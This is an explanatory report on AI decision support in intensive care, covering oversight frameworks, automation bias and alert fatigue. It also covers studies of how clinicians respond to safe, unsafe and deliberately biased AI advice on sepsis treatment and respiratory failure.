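# Training Clinicians and Hospital Oversight Committees for AI Decision Support in Critical Care

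## AI decision support in intensive care and the people who check it

AI decision support is software that uses a model fitted to past patients' records to give clinicians a prediction, warning or suggestion about a particular patient. In intensive care, most of these tools estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating or dying, or warn of sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. A smaller group suggests treatment. Hospitals generally treat the output as advice, and a doctor or nurse decides what to do.

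An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Ventilators breathe for them, drugs maintain their blood pressure, and machines may do the work of their kidneys while staff treat the underlying illness. The team includes intensivists (doctors who specialise in intensive care), bedside nurses, residents and fellows (doctors still in training), pharmacists and, in the United States, advanced practice providers (mainly nurse practitioners and physician assistants). A fall in blood pressure or oxygen can require a decision within minutes. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues, 2025) describes clinicians who must read many signals at once, anticipate deterioration, and weigh the benefit of more organ support against the harm it can cause, often with too few staff or beds.

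The unit also produces more data than anyone can read. In BetaKit's *Meet the St. Michael's Hospital doctors building an AI tool*, Bijan Teja, an ICU doctor at the Toronto hospital, says ward staff take vital signs every four hours and run blood tests perhaps once a day, while the ICU collects data every minute, including ventilator settings. A measurement taken every minute produces 1,440 values a day, compared with six for a vital sign taken on the ward.

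A model's output is hard to check in intensive care. A warning may draw on hours of readings from many sources, and a nurse who wants to test it has to find and judge those readings while another patient needs attention. *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* (Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a problem of situational awareness, which means picking out what matters in a situation, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Heavy workload and fatigue reduce this awareness, while experience of the setting improves it. Early warnings are also hard to judge because a high score in a patient who looks well may be a false alarm or may be the early sign of deterioration that the hospital bought the tool to detect, and staff at the bedside cannot yet tell which.

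### Scores, alerts, recommendations and text

The simplest output is a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a patient is to get worse. One example is the Epic Deterioration Index, from the record-system vendor Epic. A nurse starting a shift might use the score to decide which patient to see first, or might not look at it at all.

A score becomes an alert when the hospital picks a threshold and has the software interrupt someone whenever a patient's score crosses it. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically called the rapid response team, which goes to patients who are deteriorating outside the ICU. The team was activated more often and inpatient deaths fell. However, the patients were general inpatients, and the association doesn't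 show whether the alerts or other changes in the hospital reduced deaths.

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) uses the PRECISE trial as its example of a treatment recommendation. In the trial, an algorithm identifies patients with infections who may be more likely to survive on balanced crystalloid, an intravenous fluid closer in composition to blood plasma, than on normal saline. A prompt then suggests that the clinician change the fluid order. The clinician can agree in a moment, but checking the suggestion means judging whether this patient really belongs to a subgroup that the algorithm itself defined.

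Large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, produce text. At Sentara Health, a 12-hospital system in Virginia and North Carolina, case managers who plan discharges can ask for a summary of what has changed for a patient over the last 24 hours, with citations linked to the underlying chart entries, according to TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management*. An intensivist coming on duty could use the same kind of summary. The citations help a reader confirm what the summary contains, but not find what it leaves out.

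### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, including when it is wrong. *Who's really in the loop?*, a comment in *The Lancet*, describes clinicians who defer to an algorithm even when other information they have contradicts it, and attributes this to the pressures of the job as well as habits of mind. Researchers have tested for the bias by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice.

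The opposite error is to ignore good advice. It attracts less attention, perhaps because a doctor who overrules a computer looks careful. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, cites studies of complex medical reasoning in which AI systems alone did better than people using the same systems. One possible explanation is that people rejected correct answers. The studies used isolated reasoning tasks, as the article acknowledges, while an ICU doctor can also examine the patient.

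Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong. The rate at which staff accept advice is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, 80 of which are right, and two groups of staff each accept 80. The first group accepts exactly the 80 right suggestions and makes no errors. The second group cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones, so on average it accepts 16 of the 20 wrong suggestions and rejects 16 of the 80 right ones.

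Alert fatigue is the decline in attention when too many alerts are false or unhelpful, and simple arithmetic can explain it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and a model catches 80% of them and raises no alert for 80% of the rest. Both figures are well within the ranges that Żerdziński and colleagues collected for ICU early-warning models. The model raises 40 true alerts and 190 false ones, so its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 17%. A nurse who has learned from the false alerts to dismiss alerts quickly will also dismiss some of the true ones. A higher alert threshold would reduce the false alerts but miss more of the patients who deteriorate. Pinsky and colleagues call balancing sensitivity, false alarms and lead time a persistent challenge, with the best balance different for each use.

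Clinicians know that relying too much on AI is dangerous. Darla and colleagues surveyed 57 of them in early 2025 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, two thirds from ICUs and most of the others from emergency departments, and 79% agreed that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk. While 75% would trust AI for a stable ward patient, 44% would trust it for a critically ill one. The sample is small, the respondents volunteered, and several of the researchers also work on the PRECISE trial. *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (Theilen, Kramer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey from 2023 of 510 people, mostly in Europe, in which 81.4% feared that staff would come to accept AI recommendations without reflection. Neither survey shows how respondents behave when AI gives them a wrong suggestion, and worrying about overreliance does not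 prevent it.

### Four places for human involvement

The usual response to these risks is to keep a "human in the loop". The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for people who work on health data and clinical software, calls that idea widely endorsed but poorly defined. Its 2026 *Proposed Policy Positions* divide the idea into four loops, and a sepsis alert can illustrate each.

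In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to build and refine the tool. ICU nurses, for example, might say when in their work a sepsis warning is useful. The clinical loop covers the bedside encounter, including who receives and interprets the alert, how the screen presents it, and whether the clinician accepts, modifies or overrides it. The governance loop covers approval, including which units get the alert, what evidence the hospital requires first, and how many false alarms it will accept for each case caught early. Once the alert is in use, the learning loop covers who watches for drift (a change in the model's performance over time), who audits accuracy and fairness, who manages updates, and who is responsible when the model changes.

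Most discussion of human oversight covers only the clinical loop, but AMIA states that "clinician checks output" is not enough. Its first reason is that clinicians train for years in medicine and hardly at all in computation, yet hospitals expect them to understand an algorithm well enough to overrule it at the point of care. The second is that a clinician can see very little in a single encounter. An intensivist with one alert and one patient cannot tell whether the same model missed a third of last month's sepsis cases or does worse for one group of patients, because finding that out requires counting across patients. A third reason applies to adaptive systems, which keep learning after installation, so a tool that a doctor learned to trust in spring may behave differently by autumn.

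AMIA therefore wants institutions to hold authority over AI use and to supervise it continuously. At a minimum, it asks for openness about training data and model design, a clear account of intended use and limits, drug-style labels with indications and contraindications, clinical validation, and monitoring that feeds back into the tool. This is a professional body's argument, without measurements of how often bedside checks fail. AMIA also notes that people generally see clinician-mediated software as lower risk than software that acts by itself, but that lower rating has little justification if the bedside check is as weak as AMIA believes.

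A commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen sets out four conditions for the bedside check. As Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises them, the reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Training alone addresses only the first of these, because time depends on staffing, authority on the hospital's rules, and the ability to intervene partly on how the software works.

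Formal authority to override an AI tool may not help much either, because overriding is harder for the clinician than accepting the tool's output. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a thyroid specialist who judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to needless and harmful care. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and facing the consequences if the algorithm turns out to be right. The example comes from an outpatient clinic, but an ICU doctor who silences a sepsis alert is in much the same position, with less time to document the decision. The paper concludes that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, likewise observes that regulators and hospitals can do part of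 the governing, but much of it falls to the individual provider.

### How mature the tools are

Żerdziński and colleagues conducted the broadest survey of the research, covering 34 systematic reviews of AI in intensive care published between 2017 and 2025. They graded each review by the most advanced use it reported. Twenty-nine described only offline research prototypes, two described technical integration into hospital systems, and three described supervised use by clinicians. None described routine, regulated use.

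Measured accuracy was often high. The reviews mostly reported the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who later has the event above one who does not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Values for prediction and early warning ranged from 0.54 to 0.99. Few reviews reported calibration, which is whether, for example, about 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the event. Clinicians who must act on a predicted risk need good calibration at least as much as good ranking, because a model can rank patients well and still overstate everyone's risk.

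Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, one of the 34 reviews, give the underlying counts for adult ICUs. Of the 1,263 studies they found between July 2020 and June 2024, 74% had got no further than a prototype and another 24% had tested a model on data from outside its original setting. Only 25 studies, or 2%, put a model into a clinical environment, and five of those hid the model's output from staff. No study had brought an LLM into clinical work. The 25 studies mostly used different kinds of models from the early-stage ones. A third of the early-stage studies tried to predict death, but none of the 25 did, and 13 of the 25 analysed images or video.

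Publication counts can miss AI that hospitals simply buy and switch on, and hospital surveys give a different picture. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Among hospitals with predictive AI in 2023, 92% used it to predict inpatients' course or risks, and 43% used it to recommend treatments. In 2024, the first share held steady and the second rose by two points. Four in five users had models from their record system's supplier. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI, the type that includes LLMs, in their record systems in 2024.

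These figures cover whole hospitals, and the survey by Chang and colleagues counts older statistical methods and forecasts of missed appointments as predictive AI. There is less evidence from ICUs. At Emory, 22 of the 57 clinicians had used AI in practice, 16 of them at least weekly. Among the respondents of Theilen and colleagues, 36.8% regularly encountered AI, but the application they had most often come across was a ventilator mode that adjusts its own settings instead of advising clinicians; only 13.3% had ever encountered a decision support system. St. Michael's already runs an early-warning tool, ChartWatch, on its wards, but its planned ICU counterpart was not yet in any ICU when BetaKit described it. The South African hospital group Netcare has tested a deterioration model in its intensive and high care units but, as ITWeb's *Netcare submits AI clinical algorithm for approval* reports,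 still needs the regulator's permission to roll it out. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues, 2026) still finds that only a few ICU systems have been tested prospectively or improved patient outcomes. Predictive software is thus common in American hospitals, and some ICU staff already use it, mostly without published proof that it helps in a unit like theirs.

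A hospital that uses AI decision support in intensive care has to decide how much it can ask of its staff. Training is the obvious start, and 94.5% of the staff surveyed by Theilen and colleagues would take a course on AI. It is less clear what training achieves, because a clinician who knows that models make mistakes may still miss one in a particular patient on a busy night. It is also unclear what gives a committee power. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, two thirds of the hospitals with predictive AI named a dedicated committee or task force as accountable for evaluating it, but a committee can evaluate a model without being able to refuse it or switch it off. If someone does review each output before it affects care, hospitals still need to find out how to keep that review from becoming a formality, since agreeing is quick and a proper check takes time away from another patient.

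## How intensive care doctors respond to AI advice on sepsis treatment

Two research groups, one at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh and the other at Imperial College London, have given intensive care clinicians AI advice on sepsis treatment, some of it bad, and recorded what they did with it. This is one way to test whether human review is more than a formality. No participant was treating a real patient. The researchers used past patients' records, vignettes (written cases) and a mannequin, so the participants and the decision match intensive care well, but the working conditions do not.

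### The decision and how a model ranks the options

Sepsis can lower blood pressure until the organs no longer receive enough blood. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluid, which increases blood volume, and with vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels. Guidelines recommend starting with about 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient, and adding a vasopressor if the pressure stays low.

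After that first stage the guidelines help less. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma over fluids and vasopressors. Excess fluid collects in the lungs, vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and a patient with heart failure or kidney injury may tolerate neither well. The patient may later need diuretics to remove the fluid given earlier. Doctors often give a little fluid and watch how the patient responds to learn more about the illness. Practice varies widely even between units in one hospital system, and a doctor in a specialised unit told the researchers that there was no evidence for a lot of what staff there did.

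The best-known model for this decision is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It divides a patient's stay into four-hour steps and, at each step, assigns the patient to one of 750 states based on vital signs, blood tests and similar data. It then chooses among 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The model uses reinforcement learning to estimate from past patients' records how each action in each state affects later survival, and it recommends the action with the best estimate. Critics object that some of its recommendations contradict what bedside clinicians understand about sepsis. Past records can't settle the dispute directly because they don't show how a patient would have fared under a different treatment.

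### Two earlier studies

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician on the records of 18,143 sepsis patients and showed its advice to 24 clinicians. The group included 15 attending physicians (the most senior doctors on the unit), three fellows and six advanced practice providers. Over a video call, each clinician thought aloud while working through four past cases, the first without AI and the other three with it. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

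Participants chose the same combination of fluid and vasopressor as the model in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they didn't. The advice also seems to have moved them away from the usual treatment without bringing them into full agreement with the model. They fully matched the choice that most attending physicians made unaided in 63% of decisions without AI and 50% with it. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the attendings' choice, only six matched the model completely. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the recordings help to explain them. Half of the 24 clinicians accepted some parts of the advice and rejected others, which the researchers call negotiation. They might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, or agree with both but change the dose or timing. One would have given fluid first and started the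 vasopressor only if the patient hadn't responded within a couple of hours. Seven participants ignored the advice throughout, three either accepted or rejected all of it each time, and two always accepted at least part of it.

Eleven participants said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound or the patient's response to having their legs raised, which sends blood back towards the heart and imitates a dose of fluid. The model lacked this information, as did the participants during the experiment. The model's design also made it less credible. Its third fluid level was 75 mL over four hours, which one attending compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Because nobody knew the right treatment for these patients, Sivaraman and colleagues could not tell whether negotiation made decisions better or worse.

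In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) at Imperial gave 38 intensive care doctors a mix of safe and deliberately unsafe treatment suggestions. The doctors worked in a simulated unit with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The researchers wrote all the "AI" suggestions, but told the doctors that they came from a tool that had done well on past data and had not been evaluated prospectively. Each doctor saw six patients, four with safe suggestions and two with unsafe ones. The unsafe suggestions were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with an infected, leaking heart valve and high blood pressure. The group's earlier paper, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues,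 2022), had defined four such hazards for sepsis treatment with the AI Clinician. A companion paper to the 2025 study, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, reports 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels when the team tried the cases on other doctors.

The doctors examined each patient and prescribed hourly doses. They then saw the AI's suggestion, said how far they agreed with it and prescribed again. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the suggestion. This last question separates suggestions a doctor considers dangerous from those the doctor simply would not have chosen.

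Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe suggestions, or about 63 of 76, and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe suggestions, but this includes cases in which the doctor didn't stop the suggestion but asked for a senior opinion. The higher figure is generous because doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any suggestion and in 57% after an unsafe one, so some of these requests probably had little to do with the error. The researchers recorded the requests but supplied no second opinions, so the experiment can't show whether one would have caught the error.

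Doctors could also be influenced by a suggestion they refused. Festor and colleagues measured how far each doctor moved from the first prescription towards the suggested dose. If a doctor first ordered 100 mL an hour, saw a suggestion of 300 and settled on 150, the doctor had moved a quarter of the way. This fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe suggestions. In the case where an unsafe suggestion clearly shifted vasopressor doses, the shift seemed to come from doctors who had also asked for senior help, which is somewhat reassuring. The nurse then used a script to challenge each doctor's decision on one unsafe suggestion, and persuaded two junior doctors to allow suggestions they had stopped.

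Eye-tracking data, available for 19 of the 38 doctors, showed that they looked at the AI screen more after an unsafe suggestion, but did not look more at the chart or the monitor or spend longer on the AI's explanations. They may have recognised the error by comparing the dose with the one they already had in mind, which works well for gross errors but less well for plausible ones. The doctors were under no time pressure, and a third of the suggestions they saw were dangerous, so they had reason to stay alert. The 83% measured under these conditions gives little reason to expect a higher figure on a busy unit.

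### A better model on average, but not for complex patients

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, an October 2026 preprint by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, adds a standard for judging each decision, which the study of 24 clinicians lacked. The preprint begins with a test of the model alone.

This model is simpler to follow than the AI Clinician. It converts a patient's record into a set of numbers, so that similar patients have similar numbers, and finds the 100 most similar cases at a comparable level of illness. It then sorts those cases into twelve possible treatment plans, which combine four choices for volume (no fluid, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics) with three for vasopressors (none, one or several). It estimates each plan's risk as the share of the similar patients given that plan who died in hospital, and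 recommends the plan with the lowest risk.

Suppose 40 of the 100 patients received some fluid and one vasopressor, and 10 of them died, while 20 received neither and 2 died. The risks are 25% and 10%, so the model rates giving neither as better. But doctors tend to withhold treatment from patients who are recovering, so the lower death rate may be due to the patients' condition rather than the treatment decision. Matching patients on severity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because doctors also act on information that isn't in the record. Many of the 25 ICU fellows studied by Sivaraman and colleagues disagreed when the same model rated giving neither fluid nor vasopressors as the best option for two patients with low blood pressure.

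The team tested the model on 6,928 patients whose records it had not used in training. The test, called weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the model would have advised. At every four-hour step it multiplies a patient's weight by this ratio:

*probability of the actual treatment under the model's policy ÷ probability of the actual treatment under the clinicians' policy*

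For example, if clinicians gave a treatment to 60% of such patients and the model's policy would give it 90% of the time, the weight rises by half. If the model advised something else, so that its policy would give the actual treatment 1% of the time compared with the clinicians' 40%, the weight is divided by 40. A patient scores 15 for surviving and −15 for dying, with small adjustments as organ failure improves or worsens. The policy's value is a weighted average of these scores, with later ones discounted. Over dozens of steps, the weights can become so extreme that a few patients dominate the result, so the team capped the largest 0.1% of weights.

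| Patients | Number | Model's value minus clinicians' (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |
| Plausible plans that differ widely | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |
| At least four plausible plans | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |
| High organ-failure score | 1,819 | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |

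Overall, the model's policy had a higher estimated value than the treating clinicians' decisions. In three of the four groups of complex patients, the model's estimated advantage was negative, but each interval included zero, so the data don't establish that it did worse than the clinicians there. Its advantage was significantly smaller for patients with many abnormal body systems or widely differing plausible treatment plans than for other patients. Severe illness alone did not significantly reduce the advantage. A hospital that looked only at the overall result would therefore expect the model to help with difficult decisions, although there is little evidence that it does.

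### The experiment with 228 physicians

Sivaraman and colleagues then tested how physicians respond to this imperfect advice. Between October and December 2025, they collected complete responses from 228 US critical care physicians. Most were academic physicians, and 92% had more than five years in intensive care. Each physician read four to six complex vignettes drawn from real patients and chose one of 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours.

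One of the patients, given the pseudonym Margaret Kim, is a previously healthy 63-year-old with a kidney infection. Her blood pressure is 71/53 after a litre of fluid, which suggests that she needs more, but her slight breathlessness and the faint crackles in her lungs suggest that more could harm her. Her blood results have not come back.

Before recruitment, five experienced intensivists who had not seen the model's output rated every plan for every patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). The team called a plan optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. Each patient had one to four optimal plans.

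The team randomly assigned each physician to receive one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Earlier research had suggested that less directive advice would make physicians think for themselves and protect them from the model's errors. Every physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice.

| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice (simulated) |
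|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The possible benefit of the AI advice is the 9-point difference between physicians who received it (56.3%) and those who did not (47.1%), which was not statistically significant. The larger gap between 56.3% and the model's 31.8% does not measure this benefit, because unaided physicians were already about 15 points above the model. Taken alone, the odds ratio of 1.69 has a confidence interval that excludes no effect (1.10 to 2.58). But the researchers compared several pairs of groups, which makes a chance finding more likely, and after they corrected for this the p-value was 0.077, above the usual limit of 0.05.

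The team's preregistered analysis used the full seven-point ratings and found an even smaller advantage over unaided physicians, with an odds ratio of 1.22 (0.89 to 1.67). A supplementary analysis found a significant benefit after counting any good-enough plan as a success and adjusting for the quality of the advice. Overall, a single recommendation may have helped and showed no sign of doing harm on average, even though it was usually not the best plan.

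The evidence for a difference between formats is stronger. Physicians shown the recommended treatment made significantly more optimal decisions than those shown options to avoid, and the difference was also significant in the pre-registered analysis, though only just (p = 0.049). The more directive advice thus did better than one of the formats meant to protect physicians' independence. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single plan takes little effort to read and leaves more attention for the patient. Written comments give this some support, as several physicians found conflicting options frustrating or confusing, and 23 of those shown options to avoid would have preferred to be told what to do.

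### Turning poor advice into a neighbouring plan

Physicians who saw the recommended treatment chose it in 26.8% of decisions. Since 56.3% of their decisions were optimal, at least 29% must have been optimal but used a different plan. To identify those plans, the researchers arranged all the plans on a grid, with fluid volume on one axis and vasopressors on the other. They called a plan adjacent if it matched the recommendation on one axis and was one step away on the other. For example, if the model recommended up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, up to a litre of fluid with one vasopressor would be adjacent.

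When the advice was poor, 38.8% of decisions were adjacent plans, compared with 25.5% among unaided physicians, though this rise alone was not significant. When the advice was good, adjacent plans fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The two shifts differed significantly. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were also far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones. The team calls this advice adaptation and argues that physicians reconsidered the case when the advice conflicted with their view, then moved partway towards the advice.

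AI advice can lead doctors to choose a plan the model did not suggest. Sivaraman and colleagues recorded how 25 fellows, working through four of the same six patients, responded when offered a more aggressive plan than they would normally choose. For a woman with pneumonia and falling blood pressure, that plan included a second vasopressor, but one fellow wanted to give fluid first and add the drug only if she didn't respond. In the experiment with 228 physicians, participants chose a similar conditional plan for Margaret Kim 24 percentage points more often when shown the recommended treatment than when given no advice. The model could not have suggested that plan because none of its twelve options was conditional.

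There was also evidence of undue reliance in the same experiment. Unaided physicians chose the plan the model would have recommended in 8.0% of decisions, and physicians who saw the recommendation chose it in 26.8%. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Similarly, when the model listed poor options to consider, physicians chose one of them in 17.8% of decisions, compared with 1.8% for unaided physicians. When the model gave poor advice about which plans to avoid, choices of those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, even though some of them were good.

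The claim of selective adaptation is harder to judge because physicians' unaided decisions were closer to the good advice than to the poor advice. Nearly half were already one step from the recommendation when it was good, compared with only a quarter when it was poor. If the recommendation drew physicians one step closer whatever its quality, those who started one step away would adopt it, reducing the number of adjacent choices, while those who started two steps away would move next to it, increasing that number. A uniform pull could therefore produce much the same pattern as careful adaptation, and it would improve decisions wherever the best plan lay between the physician's first idea and the model's. Physicians' reports fit both accounts. Those shown the recommended treatment were more likely to say that it made them second-guess their plan, but also that it gave them their initial plan.

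The team added the adjacency analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main result, and it depends on how the plans were arranged in only six cases. With the 2023 recordings and the fellows' accounts, there is good evidence that intensive care clinicians change advice as well as accept or reject it. There is weaker evidence that they change it more when it is bad. Either way, a hospital that logs only whether staff accepted or overrode a suggestion will misread how they responded. A doctor who gives the suggested fluid but delays the suggested vasopressor has neither accepted nor overridden the advice, and the log cannot show how much the suggestion shaped the plan.

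### What vignettes and expert ratings cannot show

The expert ratings measure agreement with five respected intensivists. No patient received any of the chosen plans, so nobody knows which would have saved lives. The panel found the cases hard. Its members had to discuss 28 of the 88 plans because their ratings were more than three points apart, and for some patients the best plan scored only 5 out of 7. Physicians can also score badly for following a model that is right when the experts are wrong. If vasopressors help some patients earlier than most intensivists believe, a physician who followed a model's advice to start them early would score worse than one who rejected it. This is more than a remote possibility, because developers hope that treatment models will improve on current practice.

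The researchers deliberately selected difficult patients, so the 31.8% is not an estimate of how often the model would be right across an ordinary unit. The physicians came from two contact lists totaling about 1,700 names and had agreed to take part in a study about AI, so doctors who distrust such tools or have the least time may have stayed away.

Physicians responding to a vignette also lack the usual ways of settling a disagreement with a model. Twenty-two physicians commented that contextual details such as fluid status and bedside assessment would help them decide. At the bedside they could examine the patient, ask the nurse, give a small amount of fluid and return in an hour. A plan to add a vasopressor if the fluid fails depends on that return visit, which the experiment did not include. The physicians spent a median of 106 seconds on each case, with nobody else waiting for them.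 On a unit they might see such advice several times a shift for months, and they could learn where the model tends to go wrong or stop reading its advice closely. An online study that took most of them less than half an hour could not detect either change.

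## Whether explanations or withheld predictions help clinicians catch errors

Developers have tried two ways to make a model's errors easier to catch. One is to explain each output so that clinicians can reject those based on bad reasons. The other is to hide the outputs most likely to be wrong and leave those decisions to the clinician. Researchers at the University of Michigan have tested both on acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. Many patients need intensive care for this condition, but nearly all the participants worked in general hospital medicine, and they judged vignettes rather than real patients.

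### Heat maps and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the first experiment in *JAMA* in 2023, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes it. The 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who took part judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) was causing each patient's respiratory failure. A patient could have more than one of these conditions. According to The Hospitalist, participants read two vignettes without AI, six with it, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

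Three of the six AI vignettes included predictions from a sound model, and the other three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* explains that heat maps should let a doctor see whether a model is using the relevant part of the image. The heat maps for the age-biased model highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs, which gave anyone who understood them a reason to distrust the prediction.

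Without AI, participants judged correctly 73% of the time. The sound model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. That difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better with heat maps. Heat maps may have reduced the loss a little, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave a loss of about 4 points.

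*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss to argue that explanations can be counterproductive and that developers should focus on ways to verify outputs. The experiment shows that a hospital can't count on heat maps to protect staff from a biased model, but it doesn't show that heat maps did harm, since clinicians who saw the biased model without them lost more.

### How a correct explanation can fail

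The heat maps accurately showed what the biased model had used. To benefit from one, a clinician had to know that the colours mark what influenced the model rather than signs of disease, notice that the coloured area was irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that the high score was unreliable, and then make the diagnosis again without it. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

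Many errors would also not be visible on a heat map. If a model misclassifies fluid from heart failure as pneumonia, the map highlights the lungs, where a doctor would look anyway. The map shows where the evidence is but not how the model interpreted it, so the doctor may take a sensible location as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis.

An experiment outside medicine shows that a reassuring display can make people follow AI advice more often without helping them judge whether it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports how 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from a model that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could see what the model had concluded from each source separately. They followed the advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, although it was set to be right 75% of the time whether they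 agreed or not. Seeing the conclusions disagree did not change people's decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, but they did so by making people follow the advice more often, not by helping them tell right advice from wrong.

Accuracy can rise in this way whenever advice is usually right. Suppose a clinician makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice that is right 75% of the time, and an explanation leads the clinician to follow an additional 10% of the right advice and an additional 10% of the wrong advice. That adds 7.5 correct decisions and removes 2.5, so accuracy rises by five points even though the clinician catches fewer errors. This could explain the extra gain from heat maps on the sound Michigan model. Such gains are often small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading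 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not significant.

### Where explanations are useful

The best argument for explanations in intensive care is that they help people inspect a model before anyone uses it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a research model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many recorded variables. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death, presumably because staff or families had called the priest when they already expected the patient to die. The model would make errors if visiting patterns changed, and a doctor looking at a single high score might never find out why. An analyst with time to examine the whole model can find such a shortcut, and a committee can ask for that analysis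 before approving a tool.

Some evidence also supports explanations at the bedside. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, reports a study in which explanations improved clinicians' performance, which the researchers defined as accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Because this measure combines the two, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rejecting errors. The review also links overreliance to time pressure and to explanations that seem very reassuring.

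The benefit of explanations depends partly on experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. If junior ICU doctors fall between those groups, they may benefit most from good explanations but also be most easily misled by bad ones.

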